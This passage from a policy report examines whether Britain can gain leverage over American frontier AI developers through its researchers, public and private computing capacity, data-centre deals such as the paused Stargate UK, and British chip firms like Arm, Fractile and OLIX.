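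London's researchers meet the first condition for leverage well, since the developers need people like them. They meet the second moderately well, because some would be hard to replace. Google would struggle to replace hundreds of experienced people in a year, but OpenAI could replace 30 fairly easily, and all these companies recruit worldwide.

Researchers fail the third condition, because the British government cannot credibly withhold them. Dutch officials can keep an ASML machine in the country by refusing an export licence, but British officials cannot stop an engineer from taking a job in San Francisco or order one to stop working for Google. Ministers could raise taxes on the laboratories or refuse visas to their foreign staff, but the researchers would then leave for Paris, Zurich or California, and Britain would lose their taxes, their expertise and whatever hold it had.

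The government has more control over which researchers come to Britain. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) argues that attracting and training people is Britain's best AI strategy, because researchers often stay in the country where they get their degrees. It bases this on strong universities, the English language, easier visas for talented people and American restrictions on foreign students that have made some researchers look elsewhere.

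There is little evidence that visas have made a difference to the laboratories. City AM cites figures from the accountancy firm RSM showing that visa applications from overseas technology workers fell by 11 per cent in one quarter, while ministers were promising to fast-track AI specialists and refund their fees. But that figure covers a single quarter and the whole technology industry, so it is weak evidence about the few hundred people a frontier developer would want.

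AI researchers in London might give Britain some protection from Washington. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from access to Anthropic's models, even if they worked for Anthropic. If it issued the same order for Gemini, Google DeepMind's British researchers would lose access to the model they were building. Google would lobby hard against such an order, and officials would have to weigh the damage to an American company. This is close to the mutual dependence that Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to create.

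This protection is uncertain, though. Anthropic also employed foreign engineers in June, and that did not prevent the order. A company that feared another order might keep its most sensitive work in the United States and assign it to American citizens. The more often Washington uses these controls, the riskier it becomes for an American company to put essential research in London.

Expanding their London offices has not made the companies noticeably more accommodating either. Anthropic took space for 800 people there months before it released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI. It was hiring in London for its own reasons and had promised nothing in return.

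A smaller dispute in the first week of December had a similar outcome. Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for the parts it had blacked out of a report by METR, the American evaluation organisation, on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that MPs could not have the blacked-out parts because they could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard for others to verify.

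Later that day Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic may yet agree, and its commercial worry is reasonable. Commons committees can formally order people in Britain to produce documents, so MPs can at least summon an Anthropic executive who is in London. But Parliament has very little power to enforce such an order, and the files and the people who decide what to release are in San Francisco.

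### Founders and public servants

Researchers can also leave an American company and use what they learned there in Britain. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Nolan reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. The average funding deal for a British AI firm is a tiny fraction of that size.

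Silver's company shows that a laboratory's former staff can attract large investments to London. But $1.1 billion would barely cover the chips for one training run of the size that California's law describes, leaving little for salaries or electricity. A company that wanted to keep up would soon need far more money, as DeepMind did when it sold itself to Google. Founders can also go elsewhere. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked with Silver on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in 2024 to co-found Reflection AI in the United States.

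Experts who join the government have a better record of influencing frontier models. Hogarth went from writing about the sale of DeepMind to chairing the body that became AISI. The institute has since hired some of its technical staff from the companies it tests, and its findings helped prompt Anthropic to rebuild its classifiers. No union campaign or start-up in London has yet changed a frontier developer's product in a way that is as well documented.

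This probably makes the laboratories more valuable to Britain as a source of trained people than as something to bargain with. A researcher who wants to stop working on Gemini can join a government testing team without moving house. AISI would find it much harder to recruit in a city where nobody had trained a large model.

In January 2025 Matt Clifford became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post in which he reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford*. Ministers accepted his plan in full, so he had a great deal of influence over British AI policy, but this gave the government no new say over what the developers built.

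### People moving the other way

The laboratories that train people also outbid other employers for them. City AM cites pay data suggesting that senior AI engineers at Google in Britain can earn well over £1 million a year in total, and Chen said OpenAI's pay would be "very competitive" with DeepMind's. Few start-ups or government departments could match such pay. Dan Hyde, who runs a London recruitment firm, told The Next Web that the American companies' expansion was making it harder for local start-ups to hire. This is one recruiter's impression, and it does not measure how many British companies have lost staff or failed as a result.

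Clifford's next job raised a different concern, because a company that hires a senior official gains someone who knows how ministers think. He had stepped down as the prime minister's adviser in July 2025 but still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would become its managing director for international affairs. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. Explaining the move, Clifford said that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how their societies built and used AI, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

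He at first planned to stay at ARIA. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan that this created "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that ARIA was also a customer of Anthropic. The company said Clifford had played no part in the commercial discussions.

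Clifford decided on 6 September to resign. He said he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Jones, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). At the business secretary's request, he stayed until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. In a letter, Byrne asked how the department had assessed the conflict and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior policy jobs and large technology companies (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

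The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed in August that he would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. For his last two months they added stricter terms, under which ARIA would make no new partnership with Anthropic and would report to the department every fortnight. McDonald expressed confidence in these safeguards and asked officials to look for ways to improve how the department handles conflicts of interest.

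The safeguards dealt with Clifford's double role at ARIA, which lasted about two months. They could do little about what he had learned as a Downing Street adviser, which he took to a job that consists largely of dealing with governments such as Britain's. He might also make Anthropic more attentive to what those governments want, since he understands their worries better than most people in San Francisco. But Anthropic pays him to represent the company, including in its dealings with British ministers.

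## Can Britain trade computing capacity for access?

Coleman and Lawrence call compute Britain's most tangible form of leverage. Unlike engineers, who can leave London within weeks, a data centre cannot be moved once it is built. Coleman and Lawrence want the government to offer American companies favourable terms for putting their chips in Britain, and to ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. The terms would have to be good, because Britain has little computing capacity now and the companies can build in many other places.

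### A small share of the world's chips

The newest reliable count comes from the consultancy McKinsey, in work for the science department, DSIT (2025). In 2024 Britain had around 330 data centres, whose computers could draw 1.8 gigawatts in total, about 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. Most of this capacity did ordinary work such as running websites and databases. McKinsey estimated from a model that about 0.5 gigawatts of capacity was suited to AI in 2025.

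A single American campus is about that size. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that Amazon and Anthropic brought nearly 0.5 gigawatts online in Indiana within eighteen months. By its figures, the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, China had 14 per cent and the European Union had less than 5 per cent. That leaves perhaps 6 or 7 per cent for Britain, Japan, the Gulf states and the rest of the world.

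DSIT expected British capacity to nearly double by 2030 without new policies, but Britain's share of the world total would halve, to 1.5 per cent, because other countries are building faster. The government wants at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030 and expects private companies to build nearly all of them.

### Isambard-AI and the public machines

The state's own computers are much smaller. They form the AI Research Resource, a pool of supercomputers that academics, start-ups and public bodies can apply to use. The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which became fully operational in mid-2025. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, it has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI processor similar to the H100. In November 2025 it ranked 11th on a public list of the world's supercomputers,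 though owners of the biggest AI clusters seldom enter them. By comparison, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 newer chips in December 2025.

Isambard-AI would yield 47.7 million chip-hours a year if every chip ran without a break. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that the government's start-up fund had received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million chip-hours. That is about 17 months of the whole machine's capacity. The fund did not say over what period the companies wanted those hours, and applicants often ask for more than they expect to get. But academics and AISI need the machine too, so demand clearly exceeds supply. The government doubled the start-ups' allocation, but this does not by itself increase the number of chips.

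Training a frontier model would need far more. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. A large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that rate, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At that efficiency, the whole machine would perform about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second. It would take about seventeen and a half months to reach the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model, during which nobody else could use it.

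Training runs can rarely reach the machine's advertised speed of 21 exaflops, or 21 × 10^18 operations a second. That speed comes to nearly 4 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, four times the figure above. *UK public-sector AI compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia quotes about that rate for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The rate also assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, which is rarely possible in training. A developer that trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did with V3, might still cut the time to about nine months. Isambard-AI could complete a run the size of V3's in a little over two weeks, so it can train useful models, though not the most advanced ones.

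In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), DSIT promised to expand the AI Research Resource to 420 exaflops by 2030, twenty times its 2025 level, for a little over £1 billion. The extra chips would cost about £3.6 billion at £36,000 each, the top price DSIT gives for an H100. The plan therefore relies on cheaper chips or private partners paying part of the bill. The finished system could perform 10^26 operations in under a month. But DSIT also expects demand for compute at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, and even if that forecast is far too high, the public machines will not catch up.

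In June 2026, ministers added to the plan a £750 million machine that will join the resource in 2030 and use several kinds of chip, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), an account by a member of Isambard-AI's staff. Another £750 million is paying for a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, mainly for science. Cambridge has opened Zenith, a £36 million upgrade to Dawn that is about six times as powerful.

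A public computer can still help Britain gain influence, even if it is less powerful than those of frontier developers. AISI has a guaranteed share of the resource, and worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Developers could use such findings when they choose and clean that data. AISI needs a steady supply of chips for this research, but far fewer than a frontier developer owns.

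### Sites and power in return for models

The case for a trade starts from shortages in America. Coleman and Lawrence argue that developers there are running out of sites, power and public tolerance for data centres. The Carnegie study supports their point about public tolerance, citing polls that show data centres are unpopular and proposals by legislators in several states to block new ones. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reports that, a few days after November's midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centres.

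Under such a deal, the British government might provide land, quick planning approval, priority for a grid connection and perhaps cheaper power. It already offers versions of these in its AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for large data centres. The company would build there and guarantee British users access to its best models. Coleman and Lawrence do not set out detailed terms. A useful contract would have to specify which models it covered, how soon after their American release Britain would get them, who could use them and how much capacity Britain could count on.

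Many deals would also need a third party, because the large cloud companies (hyperscalers) own or rent most of the data centres, while the developers decide who may use their models. Google is both a hyperscaler and a developer, but Microsoft could not promise Britain access to Anthropic's Claude.

Coleman and Lawrence expect these companies to lobby for Britain if Washington restricts access again, because they would have money invested in Britain and contracts to honour. The Carnegie study calculates that a 100-megawatt centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. An interruption of three weeks, about as long as June's, would therefore put at most about $140 million at risk, and less if the owner could use the chips for something else. America's biggest technology companies are spending some $670 billion on computing this year, so a $140 million loss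 would lead them to complain but hardly to start a serious fight with the White House. If American companies accounted for most of a 6-gigawatt British industry, the same interruption could cost them billions.

The companies would also have less tied up in Britain than the size of a data centre suggests. The Carnegie study cites a Bank of America estimate that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. An owner can ship this equipment elsewhere, and replaces it every few years anyway.

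A contract could not override an American export order, just as Britain's memoranda with the developers could not in June. Commercial contracts commonly excuse a party when a new law forbids it to perform, and even if ministers won compensation, they would not get the model back. Keeping the model on servers in Britain would not help, because the company could still switch it off from California. Ministers could in theory seize the servers, but fear of that would encourage companies to keep their best models in the United States. A seized copy would also soon fall behind without the developer's updates.

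Such a contract would protect Britain better against the company's own choices. If chips ran short, as Leicht fears, a company that had promised Britain a fixed amount of capacity could not serve British customers last. The government could also ask for something closer to influence, such as a promise to show AISI every major model before release. This might have prevented Anthropic from withholding Mythos 5.1 in September, if that was the company's decision and not the White House's.

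Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that hosting can bring a country influence more directly. A government can inspect, tax and regulate a company that has invested on its territory more easily than one that serves the country from abroad. They compare large hosts to oil producers, and suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's computing capacity would be powerful if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. Britain could hardly make that threat, because switching off American data centres in Britain would hurt British users first and deter future investors.

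Regulation is a more plausible route, because Parliament could set rules for any training that took place in Britain. But training is the easiest work to move abroad, since no customer is waiting for a reply. Companies have more reason to build inference centres near British users, especially to serve banks and hospitals that want their data to stay in the country. Britain is therefore more likely to attract inference than training, although inference would give it less say over how models are built.

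### What it costs to build in Britain

Data centres in Britain face slow grid connections and electricity prices about three times those in America. Cavanaugh and Singer report that some projects face a fifteen-year wait. Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid* reports that developers of 140 proposed data centres have applied for connections totalling about 50 gigawatts, eight times the government's target for 2030. Many of these applications are probably speculative. Officials have begun to weed those out, but Coleman and Lawrence complain that the reforms are stuck in consultation.

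Coleman and Lawrence also cite the Carnegie study's estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in the United States. They attribute most of the gap to grid connections that take ten months longer. In the study, a data centre does typically take 34 months from approval to first operation in Britain and 24 in the United States, but judging by its other figures, that delay seems to explain only about a quarter of the gap.

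In the study's model, an American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay reduces that by $543 million, so a ten-month delay would cost 4 or 5 per cent of the value. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, so tripling it would cost nearly 9 per cent. Losing the tax breaks that American states typically give would cost another 3 per cent. These estimates are rough, because they apply American figures to a British site and assume that a data centre pays the full industrial price for electricity, but they suggest that expensive electricity would reduce a centre's value about twice as much as the slow grid.

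Delays and high electricity prices make it harder for Britain to offer computing capacity in exchange for access. Coleman and Lawrence want the AI Taskforce to have powers to speed up planning and connections, but they concede that it cannot control the price of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to offer speed rather than subsidies, because faster approvals cost taxpayers little and are very valuable to developers. But saving ten months would only let Britain match the United States on speed, and its electricity would still be more expensive.

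American companies that want to build abroad can also choose countries other than Britain. Running a large AI training centre costs £9.50 per watt in London, £8.40 in northern Virginia and £8.50 in Spain or Norway, according to McKinsey's figures for DSIT. The United Arab Emirates typically gets a centre running in 22 months, although the war with Iran has made the Gulf riskier. The companies need more sites, but not particularly British ones, so this asset fails the second condition for leverage.

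British customers might narrow the gap by paying more. In the Carnegie model, 5 per cent more revenue raises a centre's value by about 8.5 per cent, so customers willing to pay roughly 11 per cent extra for local computing would offset the whole British disadvantage. Some banks and public bodies may well pay that. But a company would build for those customers without special terms from the government, so it would have little reason to promise anything in return.

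### The pause of Stargate UK

The government has already tried to attract a frontier developer's computing. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a plan for data centres with Nvidia and Nscale, a young British data-centre company. It was supposed to let British organisations process sensitive data inside the country. According to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*, OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation, and said it would go ahead "when the right conditions" allowed long-term investment.

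OpenAI may have had other reasons. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had yet to make a profit, so it had reason to cut spending. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, pointed to Britain's long failure to decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, but conceded that this might be "a convenient excuse".

The plan seems never to have got far. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, July 2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently not been to a key site before announcing the project. A Chinese summary of the Guardian's investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), gives more detail. The site was a business park in North Tyneside, and people familiar with the preparations said that officials had rushed the companies into a deal because they needed something to announce. The government advertised £30 billion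 in "potential investment", of which £20 billion was notional. OpenAI responded to the Guardian by repeating its April statement, and had announced no restart by early December.

Nscale lost another partner in October when Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's £2 billion data centre in Loughton, Essex, after the date for grid power slipped to the 2030s (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Microsoft would have been the main tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. The site was meant to open in 2026, and Stargate UK had partly relied on it. Nscale says it remains committed to the site.

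In both cases Britain wanted the data centre more than the American company did. Ministers were in no position to demand guaranteed access to models in return, because the companies could easily withdraw. Britain's position could improve if building in America becomes much harder. In the same month that Microsoft left Loughton, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year ban on new data centres in the state, long one of the industry's main locations. But Britain could benefit only if it had power available when companies sought sites, and power at Loughton is now years away.

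### Enough capacity for essential services

The reserve of computing that Coleman and Lawrence want as a fallback is a more modest aim, and does not depend on American companies wanting to come to Britain. It would be under British legal and operational control, and large enough by the end of this parliament to keep critical public services, research and national security work running. The AI Taskforce would identify the services that need protecting, and publish a target for compute and power within six months. The Tony Blair Institute similarly argues that Britain should not try to compete in training frontier models, but does need the infrastructure to use AI throughout society.

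This capacity would be for inference, which takes much less computing than frontier training. DSIT estimates that the whole public sector could need up to 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, mostly for healthcare. That is twenty times what Isambard-AI and Dawn together provided in 2025, and about as much as the AI Research Resource will have after its expansion. Researchers and start-ups will be using much of the Resource, so the government would need more machines or a rule about who gives up capacity in an emergency.

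A recent private investment gives some idea of the price. Nebius, a cloud company, has pledged about £1.7 billion to bring its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027, or at least £26 million a megawatt. At that rate, 0.2 gigawatts would cost more than £5 billion. The services that could not stop would need only part of that capacity, and the government could rent it instead of buying it.

Ownership matters more than location. DSIT counts capacity as sovereign if it is in Britain and the government owns or directly controls it, which can include rented machines. An American-owned and operated data centre in Essex would not qualify, because the US government could still give its owner orders. BT and Nscale are building what they call sovereign data centres at three BT sites, which might come closer to qualifying. Almost any British centre will use American-designed chips for now. If the United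 States stopped selling new ones, the chips already installed would keep working, so Britain would have a few years to adapt.

The centres would also need a model that nobody abroad could withdraw. Coleman and Lawrence suggest open models, whose weights the government could download in advance, and want critical systems designed so that they can switch suppliers. The best open models, which are Chinese, would be good enough to summarise patient records, but perhaps not to defend a network against an attacker using the newest American model. The government would also have to check Chinese models carefully before trusting them with sensitive work. A British company, Cosine, aims to finish a coding model for users such as banks and defence firms by the end of 2026.

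With such a reserve, hospitals and government offices could keep working through an export order like June's, though with worse AI for a while. The reserve would not change how Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model, or when they release it, since neither company needs the British government's servers. Its effect on influence would be indirect, because a government that knew its essential services could survive a cut-off would have less to fear from Washington when it considered a law that American developers disliked.

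## Can British companies outside language models provide leverage?

A reserve of computers would help Britain endure a cut-off, but it would give nobody in America a reason not to impose one. A British company could provide that reason if it made something that frontier developers needed and could not quickly get elsewhere. Developers spend heavily on chips and data centres, so the most likely candidates are chip designers. Britain's other well-known AI companies sell mainly to drug makers, car makers and corporate training departments.

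### Arm's place in an AI server

Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors, and for most of its 35 years it has left other companies to make and sell the chips. Its most valuable property is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Software built for one instruction set will not run directly on a chip that uses another, so customers with a lot of Arm software are reluctant to switch.

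Arm's designs get into data centres through licences, for which customers such as Amazon and Nvidia pay a fee. Some licences cover the full design of a processor core, the unit that carries out instructions, or a larger block with many cores already joined together. Others cover only the instruction set, and the customer's own engineers design a core that implements it. The customer adds its own circuits and sends the finished design to a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. Arm then collects a royalty on each chip.

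The Arm-based part of an AI server is usually the general-purpose processor, or CPU, which loads data, schedules the work and runs the tools that AI agents use. An accelerator such as an Nvidia GPU does the heavy arithmetic of multiplying the model's weights. The CPU in each of Isambard-AI's GH200 chips, for example, has 72 Arm cores. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also designed Arm-based CPUs for their own data centres.

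Arm's data-centre royalties doubled in a year, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*. Arm has also begun selling its own chip, the AGI CPU. Arm developed it with Meta, and TSMC manufactures it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm moves beyond IP with AGI CPU silicon*. The Decoder's *Arm breaks from its licensing-only model with first in-house chip* lists OpenAI among the other partners. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Arm might struggle to supply more than the first $1 billion of orders.

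Arm meets the first condition for leverage because frontier developers and their cloud suppliers use its technology on a large scale. It meets the second only in part. In its *Form 20-F* (2025), an annual report for American investors, Arm expects that customers would face significant costs in switching, but it names two rivals: x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD use, and RISC-V, a free one that many of Arm's own customers support.

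x86 chips are the more serious substitute for now, because many AI servers already pair Nvidia accelerators with Intel or AMD CPUs. In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which will build x86 processors to connect to Nvidia's accelerators. A developer that lost access to Arm's next designs could keep training on its existing chips while its suppliers redesigned their servers. The redesign would be expensive and might take two or three years.

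### Could London withhold Arm's designs?

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought Arm for £24 billion in 2016 and still holds about 86.4 per cent, according to Simply Wall St's *Arm Holdings plc*. That stake is enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote and to change the company's constitution. SoftBank is also a large customer. In the quarter to September 2026, one agreement with SoftBank brought in $209 million of Arm's $773 million in licensing revenue, according to AlphaSense. SoftBank is among the biggest investors in OpenAI, so it would have a strong motive to fight any British attempt to cut off American developers.

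Arm's American listing matters less than its ownership. Arm floated on the Nasdaq exchange in 2023, although British ministers had lobbied for London. The listing requires Arm to disclose its finances and risks to American regulators, but it does not let the American government choose Arm's customers. Arm is still an English company with its head office in Cambridge, and British law applies to it. The American government's power over Arm comes mainly from the engineering Arm does in Texas and California, which brings some of its designs under American export rules.

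Under the Export Control Act 2002, British ministers can require a licence to export sensitive goods or designs, including designs sent electronically, and can refuse one on security grounds. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its fastest data-centre cores, the Neoverse V series, to the Chinese AI developer Alibaba because it did not expect British or American officials to approve the export. The AGI CPU contains a later core from the same series.

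Using the Act against American customers would be much harder. Most technology of this kind goes to the United States under a standing general licence. Ministers could withdraw it, but they would need a reason that the Act recognises, probably a threat to British security, and Arm or a customer could challenge them in court. An order could stop new designs from leaving Cambridge, but it could not recall designs that customers already hold. The order would also be hard to enforce against work that Arm's American engineers did in the United States.

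A British threat to cut off Arm's American customers would be hard to believe because carrying it out would harm Britain. Arm, the country's most valuable company, would lose some of its best customers and have a strong reason to move its headquarters abroad. Washington could retaliate by blocking sales of Nvidia chips to Britain, where almost every large AI computer depends on them. Through Arm, Britain shares with the United States some control over what Chinese developers can buy, but it has very little leverage over American developers.

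### Fractile, OLIX and the memory problem

Two younger companies are designing chips specifically for inference. Walter Goodwin, a roboticist from Oxford, founded Fractile in 2022, and its engineers work in London and Bristol. Goodwin argues that chips can now calculate far faster than they can fetch data (Stanciuc, 2026, *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*). Over 25 years their performance has risen about a millionfold, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read from memory, has risen about 40-fold.

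This matters because a model has to read its weights again for every token it writes. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at one byte per weight. Nvidia's B200, a chip from 2024, can read about 8 trillion bytes a second, so it takes an eightieth of a second to read the weights once. A user can therefore get at most 80 tokens a second from that chip, however quickly it multiplies. The chip can serve many users with each reading of the weights, but no single answer arrives any sooner. At that speed, an AI agent that reasons through tens of thousands of tokens before acting could spend several minutes on a single step.

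Fractile plans to stack its own memory and processing circuits, which should let data move between them much faster. Goodwin says this could make inference up to ten times as fast. He once said, based on simulations, that Fractile could run a language model 100 times faster than Nvidia's chips at a tenth of the cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic in early talks to buy inference chips from UK startup Fractile*. The company has not yet sold a chip and plans its first for 2027.

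Anthropic is interested in buying Fractile's chips, but how firmly is unclear. In August, The Next Web's *A British AI-chip startup is raising at $6.5bn after an Anthropic deal* relayed a Bloomberg report of an initial agreement to sell Anthropic about $250 million of chips. In November, the Financial Times reported only that Anthropic had expressed interest in becoming an early customer. At $30,000 each, $250 million would buy about 8,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the number in a typical cluster for training a frontier model. The purchase would be a sizeable trial for Anthropic, but Fractile has no comparable source of revenue.

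At this stage Fractile depends on Anthropic more than Anthropic depends on Fractile. Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips and is designing its own. It could also turn to Cerebras or Etched, American companies that make inference chips. Because Anthropic spreads its orders to avoid relying on any one supplier, it is unlikely to start relying on a new British one.

The agreement did not visibly win Britain any favours either. About two weeks after Bloomberg's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first showing it to AISI. The British government had no part in the chip deal, so it had little reason to expect anything in return. But this is a problem with relying on private companies for leverage, because Fractile wants to sell chips and the government would have to interfere with those sales to get anything in exchange.

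OLIX, which James Dacombe founded in London in 2024, is designing a family of inference chips, each for a different part of a model's work. UK Government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* compares them to stations on a production line. Venture investors own most of the company, which they valued at $3.3 billion in August. OLIX has the same potential customers and competitors as Fractile. The British government has agreed to buy its hardware, but no frontier developer has announced an order.

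Both companies could meet the first condition within a few years, because every frontier developer is short of fast, cheap inference. Whether they meet the second depends on how well their chips perform, and nobody outside the companies has tested them at scale. The third would be difficult to meet even if the chips performed very well, because Britain has no factory that can make processors this advanced. The governments of the places where the chips are made could stop production, regardless of what the UK government decided.

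### Medicines, driving, video and speech

Frontier developers have much less need of Britain's other leading AI companies.

| Company | Product | Main owners | Main customers | Nearest substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Models that predict the shapes of proteins and how drugs bind to them | Alphabet, with outside investors | Drug companies, including Eli Lilly and Novartis | Open models such as Boltz; other AI drug-discovery firms |
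| Wayve | Driving software that learns from video and other sensor data | Founders and investors including SoftBank, Nvidia, Microsoft and Uber | Car makers such as Nissan; Uber | Waymo, Tesla, Mobileye, Chinese suppliers |
| Synthesia | Videos with artificial presenters, made from a script | Founders and mostly American venture investors | Large companies, mainly for staff training | HeyGen; general video models |
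| ElevenLabs | Artificial speech and voice agents | Founders and mostly American venture investors | Publishers, media companies, call centres | Speech models from OpenAI and Google |

Isomorphic Labs may have the most valuable science of the four. Its models grew out of DeepMind's AlphaFold, and a drug company might find them hard to replace. But a frontier developer can train and release a language model without them. Google is the only developer with a close interest in Isomorphic, and Google's parent already owns it. If ministers stopped Isomorphic from working with American drug companies, they would hurt patients and a London employer, but Google would still be able to build Gemini.

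Wayve may offer slightly more leverage, because a system that learns to drive also learns something about how objects and people move, which is knowledge that robot developers want. However, Alphabet owns Waymo, which has far more experience of driverless operation, and other developers can buy or record their own video. Wayve also trains its software on Microsoft's cloud and uses Nvidia's chips in cars, so the US cutting off access would probably hurt Wayve sooner than the UK doing so would hurt Microsoft or Nvidia.

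Synthesia and ElevenLabs compete with the frontier developers more than they supply them. OpenAI and Google can already generate speech and video. Customers may prefer the specialists' voices or editing tools, but a developer that lost access to them could use its own models the same day. ElevenLabs is also only partly British. It has a large London office, but its founders are Polish and its parent company is incorporated in Delaware.

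Roa Powell, of the think tank IPPR, told Martin that Britain's comparative advantage lies in specialist products built on frontier models, though she also wants the country to strengthen chip design. Building such products may be good for economic growth, but it gives leverage to the frontier developers, because a company whose product runs on Claude or GPT needs the model's developer, and the developer has many other customers.

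### British companies that do train language models

A few British firms train their own language models. Stability AI, a London company best known for its image generators, released one with 12 billion weights in 2024. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took less than 1/300 of the 10^26 operations California uses to define a frontier model.

Cosine, a venture-backed London start-up, is the most relevant company now. Its planned coding model, Lumen Sovereign, is for banks, defence firms and others that want to run AI on their own machines. Its earlier coding agent, Genie, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that Cosine had trained further on examples of programmers at work. The nearest substitutes for Lumen Sovereign are open models from China and France, which customers can also install themselves. For customers with less need for secrecy, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI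 are also close substitutes.

The computing available to British start-ups gives some idea of how far they are from the frontier. Sovereign AI says that some of the companies seeking time on public supercomputers are building frontier models, but the 200-odd applications were for an average of about 330,000 chip-hours each. On Isambard-AI's chips, an efficient training run of that size would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a sixth of what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024 and a two-hundredth of the Californian figure.

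A small company can do better than these numbers suggest if it starts from an open model and trains it further for one kind of work, because it benefits from all the computing used to train the original. Cosine might get within several months of the best coding models this way, at least on the tasks its customers care about. It would still be behind the frontier, and Anthropic and OpenAI have no need to buy its models.

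### What the government can buy and block

The government has several ways to help such companies grow and keep them British. Sovereign AI, the state venture fund, began with £500 million. By the summer it had bought shares in five start-ups, including OLIX, and given six more other kinds of support, such as time on public computers. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the fund. In November the fund invested in Fractile alongside the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor.

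Fractile's November round raised more than £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). That is as much as the fund had at its launch to support all its companies. Four American venture firms led the round, and Alphabet's investment arm took part. The state will therefore usually be a minority shareholder, and a minority shareholder can rarely stop the others from selling.

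The government provides some of its support through contracts. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports that Arondite won £3.1 million for battlefield AI and Doubleword won £2 million to make models cheaper to run on British infrastructure. Both sums are small by industry standards.

The larger effort is the UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which ministers published on 8 June and value at over £1.1 billion. About two thirds of the money is for the £750 million public supercomputer due in 2030. Another £120 million goes to research, prototypes and testing, and £80 million to training engineers. Up to £150 million will go into a fund run by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm that is opening its first foreign office in Britain.

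The supercomputer budget includes £400 million for specialised chips, of which £150 million is an advance market commitment. Under such a commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product that is not yet ready for sale. The company developing it can show the promise to investors, who are then more willing to fund the final stages. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) explained that ministers wanted to stop chip companies from leaving for the United States.

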